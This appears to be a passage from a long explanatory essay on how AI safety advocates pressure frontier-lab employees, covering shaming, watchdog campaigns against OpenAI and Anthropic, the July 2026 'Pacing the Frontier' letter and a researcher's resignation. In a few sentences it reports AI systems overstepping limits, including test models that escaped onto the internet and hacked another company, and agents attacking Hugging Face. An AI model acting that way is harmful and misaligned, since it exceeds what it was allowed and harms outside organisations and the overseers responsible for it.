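High stakes don't justify shaming innocent people either. An advocate might sincerely believe that shaming a few engineers is acceptable if it improves humanity's chance of survival. Someone who believes just as sincerely that slowing AI will let millions of sick people die could use the same reasoning to shame safety advocates. A limit on how people treat opponents is useful only if it applies when people feel certain, since that is when they are most tempted to ignore it.

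### Is it fair to express it?

Even if blame is deserved, the response should fit the person's part in the harm. A participant in the Soares thread agreed with Miller that the people responsible for building superintelligence should face serious social consequences, but objected to extending those consequences to everyone associated with them. Miller largely agreed, and said he did not object to people who build narrow products such as self-driving cars. That exempts people according to the product they work on, but his proposal still treats a lab's receptionist, safety researcher and chief executive alike.

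Public shaming is hard to keep proportionate because the person who starts it can't control how far it goes. A critic may want an engineer to feel uncomfortable for an afternoon, but a thousand strangers may repeat the criticism for a week. Executives usually have press officers and large audiences, while a junior employee may have neither and may need the company's permission to reply. It is therefore fairer to criticise executives by name for their decisions than junior staff for where they work.

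Nobody owes a lab employee friendship, so advocates can shun them socially. Elmore, for example, is free to avoid parties where she would have to pretend to approve of someone's job. But conferences and journals are supposed to judge work on its merits. If a safety conference rejects a researcher's paper only because they work at OpenAI, the audience may also miss a warning that someone outside the company couldn't have given. Organisers can avoid most of these problems by refusing a lab's sponsorship or recruitment stall while still accepting its employees' research.

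### Would it help?

Shame works best on people who care what the person shaming them thinks. A reader of Miller's proposal said that stigma needs a captive audience, and that most lab employees can ignore AI safety advocates. Someone who thinks the danger is nonsense has little to lose if an advocate stops inviting them to dinner. The employees with the most to lose already share the advocates' fears, know them and want their respect. Shaming would therefore tend to punish the most conscientious employees first.

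When Joseph Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he published a long explanation in which he conceded much of the case against working there. Elmore responded on X with "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, a question-and-answer piece with her. Engineers who join a lab without explaining themselves rarely attract that kind of attention. If candour brings more criticism than silence, others in Carlsmith's position will learn to say less, and advocates will lose some of the best accounts of how worried people justify these jobs.

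Elmore's side can reasonably reply that someone who sees the danger clearly and joins anyway has less excuse than someone who doesn't see it, and that a respected safety researcher may do more for a lab's reputation than an unknown engineer. Shaming can also influence onlookers. The question-and-answer piece was written by someone who, before seeing Elmore's post, had felt that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding. If one word makes others reconsider taking a similar job, it may matter little whether it persuaded Carlsmith.

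In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the podcast host Liron Shapira asked Elmore directly about public shaming. She criticised several respected people, including Shapira himself and Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning about AI. Shapira credited her with a record of making unpopular truths easier to discuss, but objected when she psychoanalysed the people she criticised. Claims about people's motives are much harder to check than claims about their actions, and a wrong guess gives them an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the criticism. Widening the accusations to allies also leaves a movement with less energy for confronting the companies.

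Shunning also reduces what advocates can learn. Lab employees are well informed and will notice technical mistakes in an advocate's arguments, so campaigners who speak only to the public and to one another get fewer corrections. Elmore is right that contact with lab employees can distort an advocate's judgement, but isolation can too. Advocates who have stopped talking to lab employees may, for example, keep attacking a plan that the company dropped months ago.

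*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post mainly about rival leaders, argues that conflict can be constructive because two sides that disagree may still look for a solution that suits both. They have little reason to look once each believes the other wants to destroy it. If the same is true of conflict with lab employees, a worried engineer and a protester who want the same safety rule might never find out that they agree.

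Commenters on the post pointed out that enmity is sometimes already one-sided. If one group is endangering another while believing that it is helping, anger may help the people in danger defend themselves better. One commenter compared AI developers to a scientist who experiments on people without their consent, and saw no room for compromise. Another replied that advocates could still demand that the work stop without calling the people who do it murderers. An employee who accepts that label might behave worse, and a colleague who could have talked them out of the work might decide that they can't be persuaded.

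Miller's reply that a decade of conversation has failed is strongest if success means that the labs have stopped, which they haven't. But more lab employees now say in public that they are worried, as the July 2026 letter showed, and it would be strange to give up on talking to them just as many have begun to agree. Alarming incidents may have persuaded them more than conversation did, though an employee frightened by an incident still needs someone to talk to about what to do next.

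Elmore's offer to help people leave meets part of that need, but it mainly suits employees who have almost decided to go. Someone still unsure may not want to contact a person who has called lab employees complicit. If other advocates also shun that employee, the friends who remain are more likely to work at the lab. That would strengthen the influence Elmore fears and make resigning lonelier.

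## How is public criticism of a lab made and answered?

Advocates who don't want to shame or shun employees can criticise the lab and its leaders instead. They hope that staff will read the criticism and pressure their managers or leave.

An early public appeal to Anthropic's staff, the anonymous post *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, went badly. One reader suspected that people at Anthropic were already weighing the same considerations. Another disliked the post but wanted someone to write a more detailed one, because newcomers to AI safety tended to trust Anthropic for its links to effective altruism. The author later deleted most of the post.

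### After OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within days, and the safety advocates on the board lost their seats. Soon afterwards, a writer on an effective altruism forum argued that it was time for gentle pushback. The writer said the community had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade ingratiating itself with OpenAI, in the belief that board seats would give it influence. The writer thought Altman, Microsoft and the employees had won a say partly because they were willing to use pressure, and that safety advocates should learn to do the same.

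The proposals included an open letter about Altman's conduct, an investigation of the allegations against him and a push for more government scrutiny. The writer also knew many employees who had signed the letter against the board, and planned a "gentle but probing" conversation with each of them. These employees had demanded the directors' resignation before learning why the board had acted. If a friend at ExxonMobil had done the same to the company's environmental oversight board, the writer would have wanted an explanation. It is fair to ask employees about this, because they chose to do it in public.

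One reader replied that Altman had just outplayed two senior effective altruists and that a campaign against him could easily backfire. The reader also thought some of the proposals were aggressive, and that advocates should admit it if that was their intention. Someone else answered that Altman had won inside a company where Microsoft and the staff stood to gain from racing ahead, but that politicians had different incentives because the public increasingly wanted regulation.

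### The Midas Project's campaigns

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, in early 2024 and modeled it partly on campaigns over the treatment of farm animals. A reader of his announcement warned that AI companies probably worried less than food companies about their public image and more about regulation and losing staff. The reader suggested aiming more of the campaign at employees, though probably without picking on individuals. Johnston welcomed the advice.

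The Midas Project has since concentrated on documenting what companies do. In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, it and The Tech Oversight Project published "The OpenAI Files". According to their *New Report from Tech Watchdogs Exposes OpenAI's Troubled History* (2025), they used more than 200 sources, including public testimony from dozens of former employees, who supplied much of the evidence. They alleged that OpenAI had broken safety commitments and had silenced critics with restrictive agreements and threats to their shares.

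Around the time OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, it served Johnston with a subpoena at his home as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that at least seven nonprofits critical of the company received subpoenas. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee the project had talked to and what it had told them. He later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the project because of the news coverage. Whatever OpenAI intended, former employees who read about such a demand have a reason not to talk to a watchdog.

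In September 2026 the project accused OpenAI of breaking a California law, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, relaying a report by Fortune, says the project found no such levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it complied with the law and had assessed the models under an older framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. The project replied that the older framework had no separate assessment for loss of control.

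This complaint is easier to evaluate than a general charge of recklessness, because anyone can compare OpenAI's promise with the documents it released. Whether the older framework satisfies the law is a legal question. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the suit is not evidence that the Midas Project's complaint worked. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that the attorney general accuses the company of inadequate safety procedures and of misleading the public. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem that all the major labs face.

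A watchdog that criticises a company can also praise its staff. When employees of rival labs signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, Johnston told Fortune that so much agreement among competitors was "striking" and a warning to take seriously.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin wrote the most detailed criticism meant for one lab's staff. He had organised protests in Russia, hoping to help build a democracy there through non-violent resistance. In a short post, he told Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, on politics and to think for themselves. Samin said dozens of people who did capabilities work at Anthropic would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If they came to believe Anthropic was much like its rivals, they would lose their reason for working there.

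In November 2025 he published a much longer post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He asked employees what evidence would make them leave, and urged those working on capabilities to consider stopping or to press for stronger governance. The table lists his main accusations.

| Charge | Samin's evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic broke assurances that it would not push AI capabilities forward | Recollections of two early investors and a writer who had spoken to Amodei | Some employees said this had been a priority for a time, never a commitment |
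| Anthropic quietly weakened its safety policy | Successive versions of the policy | A reader noted that a journalist had reported one change on the day it happened |
| Anthropic tried to weaken and kill a California safety bill | Anthropic's letters and anonymous sources | An employee called the first part "complicated" and the second false |
| Its policy chief, Jack Clark, made a false claim about a New York bill | Clark's public statement and the bill's scope | The bill's author also called Clark's statement misleading |
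| Clark lobbied a congressman to override state AI laws | Anonymous sources | A reader said nobody could judge this without more context |
| Anthropic made departing staff sign secret agreements not to criticise it | Public statements by a former employee and others | Anthropic said it was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns |

The evidence about the safety policy is the easiest to check. In October 2023 Anthropic promised to plan its finances so that it could pause training if necessary, and to define the tests for each level of dangerous capability before training models at the level below. It later removed both promises. Samin found no announcement of the first change, and Anthropic acknowledged the second only in a later list of revisions.

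The documents show that Anthropic changed its promises, but they don't show why. Samin argued that leaders who were just learning would sometimes become more cautious, whereas Anthropic's changes kept moving it closer to OpenAI. That is a reason for suspicion, but competition could also push honest leaders in one direction. Those leaders would still owe a clear explanation to employees who had joined because of the old promises.

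The California bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to adopt safety protocols and follow them. Anthropic opposed letting the state enforce those protocols before any harm occurred. After legislators accepted most of its amendments, the company wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Samin said Anthropic's statement was not formal support, and that it let the company tell its investor Amazon one thing and its employees another. An Anthropic employee answered that the strong version of the bill could not pass, so the company had tried to get a weaker one through.

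Samin also claimed that Anthropic had behaved better than other labs over the bill only because its staff pushed back. The employee called that false too. If Samin is right, employees have already changed Anthropic's conduct once, and criticism that reaches them could lead them to do so again. But he relied partly on people he couldn't name, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

Clark's statement about New York's RAISE Act is easier to check. He warned that large fines for minor violations threatened smaller companies, but the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. Samin called this a lie and said Clark would have known the threshold. A critic of the post cited that sentence as one where readers couldn't tell evidence from inference. The bill's text can show that Clark was wrong, but not whether he knew the threshold.

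### What Anthropic's staff disputed

The employee who disputed the claims about SB 1047 works on alignment at Anthropic. He said he had non-public information that pointed to a very different conclusion, and that several of the claims came from people he knew had lied about the company before. In other cases he agreed with the underlying fact but not with Samin's interpretation of it. He still thought that working at Anthropic, even outside safety, was a great way to make AI safer. He had also written down what would make him quit in protest, which partly answers Samin's question to employees.

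Samin asked which facts were wrong and offered to take corrections privately. Another reader complained that the employee's comments often gave outsiders nothing to evaluate, so he was in effect asking them to defer to his judgement. Samin's readers have the same difficulty with his anonymous sources.

Staff also disagreed with Samin about governance. He suspected that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, might have little real power. One defender replied that the trust appoints a majority of the board, is consulted on changes to the safety policy and receives reports before Anthropic releases a model. This reply doesn't settle whether the directors the trust appoints could fire the chief executive, which was one of Samin's doubts. The answer may depend on an agreement with investors that Anthropic had not published.

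Readers argued about the post's tone as much as its facts. One reader, who had most of his wealth in OpenAI shares, thought "untrustworthy" was too vague to help anyone. He wanted Samin to pick a few charges he could prove, state the standard Anthropic should have met and show how it fell short. Samin replied that a short verdict on a complicated organisation can still be accurate. When the reader speculated that Samin's Russian background explained his suspicion of powerful institutions, Samin rightly objected that his origins had nothing to do with the evidence. The exchange drew attention away from Anthropic.

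Samin corrected the post. He had quoted an Anthropic employee as saying in 2023 that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not lead. A reader pointed out that this was another person's recollection of a conversation. Samin first labelled the quote as approximate, then removed it and apologised. He also narrowed a claim about who had noticed one of the policy changes.

Part of Samin's case has since weakened. He had complained that Anthropic's leaders and employees told people at AI safety events that a global slowdown would be good if possible, while the company did not call for one. In July 2026 Amodei and several co-founders signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Their signatures don't show that Samin's criticism persuaded them, or that Anthropic will support laws to enforce a slowdown.

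### Must critics try to persuade the staff?

Samin also wrote that nobody at Anthropic had a credible technical plan for controlling AI much smarter than people. One reader asked him to propose a specific alternative and to "identify cruxes", the points on which a change of mind would settle the disagreement. Another critic of Anthropic rejected this standard, arguing that if a company is endangering everyone, people may simply try to stop it, including through social censure. He thought Anthropic's employees would be the hardest people to convince anyway, because they had so much money at stake.

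Much of the disagreement was about consequences. A defender argued that an employee who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic is first to build AI as capable as people, and 30% if a rival is, might reasonably stay. Samin replied that anyone who believed those estimates should publicly ask the government to stop every company, including Anthropic. He also pointed out that the comparison ignores the danger from rivals who carry on after Anthropic has succeeded.

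A critic who asks Anthropic's engineers to resign needs to write differently from one who seeks a new law, because the first has to win the engineers over. Samin was trying to reach people who wanted to work at Anthropic, so he had good reason to answer their best arguments.

### Should the company see a draft first?

A lab that sees a criticism before publication can correct mistakes and have its reply published alongside. The case for asking first is strongest when the facts are uncertain. Samin once posted a rumour, labelled as such, about a biology start-up with links to OpenAI, hoping the company would answer his questions. He later said he would probably have deleted the post if the company had privately explained its security precautions. If a private answer could have satisfied him, he should have asked for one before publishing, although a company may ignore a stranger until the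 question is public.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time of Musk's lawsuit, and said this raised questions about the project's transparency. Johnston replied for the project that it was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk and would have said so if OpenAI had asked.

The main argument against showing a company a draft is that it gives the company time to brief its employees, consult lawyers or look for the source of a leak. Critics also have less need to show a draft when they are only comparing published documents. A critic who has doubts about sharing a draft can send a few factual questions with a short deadline instead. Advance notice to Anthropic also wouldn't have caught every mistake in Samin's post. To correct the misattributed quotation, he needed to ask the person who remembered the conversation.

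### How far can readers trust anonymous sources?

Anonymous sources can reveal information that isn't in public documents, but readers can't judge the sources' motives. Samin said he had seen supporting documents in some cases, and had left out claims that might identify a source or that he couldn't confirm independently. Yet he included one allegation, about Anthropic's motives for supporting export rules, that he admitted he hadn't confirmed with several sources. Such a caveat helps careful readers, but others may repeat the allegation without it.

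Samin wrote that Clark had pushed Congressman Jay Obernolte in December 2024 to have federal law override state AI laws. A reader asked whether Obernolte had already been planning this, in which case Clark might only have been responding. An anonymous account that leaves out this context gives employees little to act on, though they can at least ask Clark, as Samin had once suggested about a different meeting.

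### When is it fair to name an employee?

Critics can fairly name Clark and Amodei when discussing decisions the two helped make. An employee whose only connection to a dispute is personal has a much stronger claim to be left out of it.

In early 2026, a dispute arose over two California ballot measures that Alexander Oldham had proposed to create state watchdogs for AI companies. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked into his background, found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and asked a state watchdog to investigate his connections to the tech industry. Oldham said that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years and that her job was a coincidence. Anthropic, which also opposed the measures, rejected "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees".

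OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether a competitor was secretly behind the measures. A family tie was reason enough to ask, but it wasn't evidence that a competitor was involved, and OpenAI could have asked without exposing her to publicity. Junior staff deserve at least as much restraint.

### Can employees answer freely?

Employees often know the most relevant facts but can't share them. Until 2024, some people leaving Anthropic signed agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic said it regretted that some terms had been unclear. A former employee said the terms of his agreement had been perfectly explicit, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. Current staff still have to protect confidential information, and anything they write may look like an official statement.

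An OpenAI researcher who joined the argument about Samin's post disputed that either company was untrustworthy, but said a comment thread was the wrong place to argue about it. He pointed to interviews, panels and public question sessions with OpenAI's leaders. Another participant asked whether anyone had ever used them to question a leader at length about the company's opposition to regulation.

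Some of the debate is hidden from outsiders. Anthropic employees have described internal meetings and chat channels in which colleagues asked Amodei hard questions and he gave answers they found convincing. Critics therefore can't assume that employees who say nothing in public have no answer or haven't raised the matter, though private answers can't be expected to reassure outsiders who haven't heard them. A lab could help by letting staff discuss published policies under their own names and by publishing its reasons when it changes a safety promise.

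## What are employees asked to do, and have they done it?

Advocates ask lab employees for things ranging from a remark on a podcast to a resignation. The request that the largest number have met is mild. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. Far fewer have resigned with a public warning, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic that September. They cited competition between labs, their employers' conduct and AI models that had escaped from tests, rather than anything protesters had said.

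### Seven requests

| Request | Why advocates make it | Cost to the employee | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say publicly that you favour a halt | Officials learn what insiders think | Perhaps influence at work | A halt may be unachievable or unwise |
| Press management from inside | Managers may listen to colleagues they trust | Time and some goodwill | Managers can listen politely and carry on |
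| Refuse certain work | It slows the most dangerous projects | Promotion, perhaps the job | A colleague can take over |
| Strike | It stops many people's work at once | Pay, perhaps the job | It fails unless many colleagues join |
| Blow the whistle | Outsiders get evidence they couldn't see | Legal risk, and perhaps a career in the industry | Much of what worries advocates is legal and already public |
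| Resign quietly | The lab loses a skilled worker | Salary and future shares | Nobody outside learns why |
| Resign and give the reason | The lab loses a worker and the public hears a warning | The same, and perhaps friends and future employers | The lab loses an internal critic |

An employee can meet some of these requests without agreeing to a halt. Engineers who think a ban would be a mistake can still refuse to work on AI that builds its own successors, or report a safety promise that the company has secretly broken. Whistleblowers need evidence of something hidden, though, so an employee who only believes that superintelligence will kill everyone can publish that opinion but has nothing to blow the whistle on.

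Refusing work has more effect if the employee tells managers why. A researcher who moves to another team or resigns without giving a reason may slow a project slightly, but managers can't respond to an objection they haven't heard.

### The case for speaking out

*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025) addressed people who had joined labs to make AI safer, but who thought the race between labs was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction and would have preferred a ban. It asked them to say so publicly, and accepted that they might keep their jobs. It asked those with influence to get their lab to promise not to retaliate, and to tell the public if the lab refused. It also asked people outside the labs to praise anyone who joined a lab and spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of anyone who joined and stayed silent. *Lying is Cowardice,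 not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) had already made a harsher version of the same demand.

Bagiński and Buteau base their argument on the stag hunt, a game theory problem. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If nobody knows that the others want the stag, everyone sensibly goes after rabbits. In the post, an international ban is the stag and small safety improvements inside a lab are the rabbits. Bagiński and Buteau argue that employees can keep working on these improvements while announcing that they would join a collective effort for a ban. They point out that the United States did not cut its nuclear arsenal on its own, but people still made clear that they wanted a negotiated solution.

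The authors also wanted evidence of motive. Someone who takes a lab job to reduce the danger looks much like someone who takes it for the salary and mentions safety to keep the respect of worried friends. A public statement that annoys colleagues helps tell them apart.

Buteau had asked friends at labs to make such a statement. They typically feared losing face with colleagues or even being fired. Buteau thought this fear made no sense, because an employee who wants the government to restrict every company is more loyal than one who asks their own employer to accept restrictions alone. Buteau felt betrayed that these friends would do so much more to accommodate their colleagues than they would for someone campaigning for a treaty.

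One reader called the request to outsiders a threat. An author replied that it was more like the dirty looks people get for taking too much pizza at a conference. Either way, the social pressure makes employees' statements less informative. If employees lose their friends' respect by staying silent, outsiders can't tell whether those who speak up support a ban or just want to keep their friends.

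### Nanda and Soares disagree

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most detailed reply. He didn't think a ban was remotely achievable, and expected governments to implement one badly even if some important people supported it. He also didn't think alignment was so difficult that every other plan was doomed. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He asked readers to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that lab staff were corrupt.

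Nate Soares answered that employees should speak even if a ban was unlikely. Officials look to the labs to judge whether the danger is real, and he thought they were confused partly because people at the labs never said the world would be better off without the race. A lab that warns of "lots of risk" may seem to be advertising its own importance, but an employee who says "please shut everyone down including me" is harder to suspect of self-interest. Soares said several elected officials had noticed that nobody at the labs was saying this.

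Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when Geoffrey Hinton had already done so and the labs' chief executives had not called for a shutdown. He said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, made such a statement. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and eventually what the lab's leaders could say.

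Nanda and Soares came closest to agreeing about work inside the labs. Nanda recommended writing an internal memo, or sharing frightening examples of AI behaviour in popular company channels. He feared that public statements would lead senior managers to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. Soares agreed that, for a researcher with no public profile, a brave attempt to change the lab's culture was probably better than a public statement.

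They disagreed more sharply about interviews. Nanda said that large companies let staff talk to the media only if they trust them to avoid embarrassing headlines. A researcher who called the race insane on a podcast would probably lose permission to give interviews, and one who repeatedly ignored instructions might be fired. He considered this normal corporate caution. Soares wanted researchers to mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that stopping would be better. If a company punished them for that, he thought they should challenge the decision and, if that failed, consider leaving and telling the public why.

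Nanda advised the public to assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He admitted that people who didn't know this might draw wrong conclusions from one of his own interviews. This concedes much to Soares, because officials who hear a calm safety researcher on a podcast may not know what they have left out. Nanda's fear of losing influence could still be justified, since only people inside Google can judge how its managers would react.

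A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. At OpenAI, this person felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when they were roughly indifferent about leaving. They suggested that employees look for actions so reasonable that firing someone for them would embarrass the company. They also argued that a few honest people can change opinion, and cited how private lobbying in Washington lost its importance after ChatGPT. Another commenter objected that ChatGPT changed minds by showing what AI could do, which is evidence for the power of demonstrations rather than of brave individuals.

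### What other employees said

The social penalty for speaking out seems to vary between labs. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote that the world's approach to AI was "incredibly reckless" and was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. The researcher regularly said such things inside Anthropic with little social penalty, but didn't expect that to be true elsewhere. An OpenAI employee who was happy to accelerate capabilities thought superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity but very unlikely to cause a disaster in the next few decades. They opposed a pause, partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, but supported banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

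Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that it seemed really bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it killing everyone, and that he wished people could coordinate not to do so. Many readers thanked him. Nanda thought this statement was much weaker than the one the post asked for, because even someone who opposed any government ban could agree with it. The authors welcomed Gao's statement but said it wasn't all they wanted.

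One commenter had signed a 2023 public letter calling for a pause and now thought it premature. They worried that asking too early would use up political support that might achieve more later, when there was better evidence of misaligned AI. One of the authors replied that employees could say a coordinated stop would be better than the race without demanding one immediately. That answers the worry about timing, but makes the request milder and easier for a company to tolerate.

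### Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI

Soares's main example of a resignation that changed what others could say was that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign its agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

He said he resigned because of OpenAI's conduct. He had worked on AI risk before he joined, so he didn't need protesters to explain the danger to him. His refusal to sign probably attracted more attention than his resignation, because it exposed a practice that the public could easily recognise as unfair. Nanda thought companies' media rules were much more reasonable, so he doubted that a researcher who left over them would attract as much attention.

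### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of July 2026, asked for much less than Bagiński and Buteau had wanted. It warned that AI research done by AI could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It said that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

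A copy of the list saved on launch day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nanda, Gao, Joseph Carlsmith and Dario Amodei signed, as did Boaz Barak, who had objected to talk of stigmatising lab staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The estimate is rough because it relies on LinkedIn for the size of each company, but senior researchers clearly signed at a higher rate than other staff.

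Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the launch-day list, 267 people, were anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, but others may have worried about their managers, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. If employees hesitate to put their names to a request their own company supports, they would presumably hesitate more to put their names to a call for a ban.

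The letter doesn't refute Nanda's prediction that fewer than 50 lab employees would ask for everyone to be shut down, because signing it didn't mean asking for a shutdown. Nanda himself signed because he thought coordinating a change of pace would need preparation, so it was obviously good to have the option. Vie McCoy of OpenAI opposed a stop but signed the letter, calling it the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". Gao thought coordination to slow down was necessary for survival.

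Soares said the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but still played down the danger. Its opening says that a better future is "not guaranteed", which he compared to engineers talking about better commutes when experts disagree about whether their bridge will collapse. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from hacking to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Soares's fears, thought the vagueness was right because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things were. A blunter letter would have told officials more about what each signatory believed, but far fewer people would have signed it.

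A week after the launch, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter and cited "serious warnings from the people building" AI, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026). This supports Soares's claim that officials listen to lab staff, although Gottheimer also mentioned AI models that had hacked real organisations.

The companies' support is harder to interpret. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York legislator who said tech companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". The letter made no demands of the companies themselves, so endorsing it committed them to little. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the lab Thinking Machines, said when he signed that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

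### Did outside pressure produce the letter?

The outsiders known to have helped with the letter were organisers rather than protesters. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. None of the signatories Mowshowitz quotes mentions marches, hunger strikes or shaming.

They had more immediate reasons to be alarmed. A week before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company, as Gold reported for CNN in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capabilities. Anthropic said its research on self-improving AI,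 published the month before, had pointed to the need for ways to slow down.

Government pressure may also have mattered. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and that officials' findings led OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies that already face restrictions have a reason to prefer rules that also bind their competitors. This explains the endorsements better than why individual engineers signed.

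Protesters may still have had an indirect effect, by making the subject easier to raise at lunch or by making a letter about "pacing" look moderate beside demands for a permanent ban. Signatories might not notice such an influence or want to admit it, so their stated reasons can't rule it out. Those reasons, the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of stopping alone, do show what the signatories thought would justify their decision to colleagues.

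### Coxon resigns from Anthropic

Coxon had signed the July letter while at Anthropic. On 7 September he announced that he was leaving, after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

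Two of his colleagues publicly backed parts of his account without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

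Their posts are close to what Bagiński and Buteau had asked for a year earlier. The posts made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, and they suggest that senior safety staff at Anthropic can be blunt in public. A junior engineer might not have the same freedom. Neither post, as Nolan quotes it, calls for a ban.

According to Nolan, Coxon said he resigned because of the two companies' conduct and the race between them. He may have walked past Stop the AI Race's protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters, but he doesn't credit them in any of his quoted remarks. His appearance at a protest in November followed his resignation, so it doesn't show that protests led him to resign.

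Coxon also urged other researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like. He asked whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which an employee could do without resigning.

### Speaking out, striking or quitting

Speaking out is the easiest of the three to repeat. An employee who signs a letter in July can give an interview in August while still seeing what the company is doing. Someone who quits can make a more convincing statement because they have given up money to make it, but they soon know less about what is happening inside. Coxon's case suggests that resignations and statements from current employees work well together, since his departure attracted attention and Hubinger and Marks could confirm parts of his account from inside the company.

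A strike would put more direct pressure on a lab than either, and the strikers could go back to work once the company agreed to their demands. The July letter is a poor basis for a strike because its request was addressed to the US government, and Amodei signed it too, so Anthropic's staff have no dispute with him over it. Strikers need a demand that their managers can meet and have refused, such as a public commitment to a conditional pause.

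If only the most worried employees strike or quit, many of them will be safety researchers, and the lab may go on training more powerful models with fewer people checking them. To put pressure on the company's main business, capabilities researchers would have to take part, and they may be harder to persuade.

Some of them might join if they knew others would. The Anthropic capabilities researcher who favoured a moratorium wrote that they would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way, but didn't believe they did. Employees could test this with a conditional pledge, promising to stop capabilities work only once an agreed number of researchers at each major lab had promised the same. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until then, so nobody would have to risk their job by going first.

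## Does confrontation work?

Confrontation usually makes the public think worse of the people doing it, though it may help more moderate groups with the same cause. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on protests about climate change and the treatment of animals. Much less is known about how confrontation affects lab employees' views, and no lab is known to have met a demand made by protesters at its offices.

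Confrontation can affect employees' views, the company's conduct, public support, and recruitment to the movement. These outcomes need to be considered separately because a tactic can succeed at one and fail at another. A blockade, for example, might irritate engineers at the company and turn the public against the protesters, but still bring in new volunteers.

### How people react to being judged

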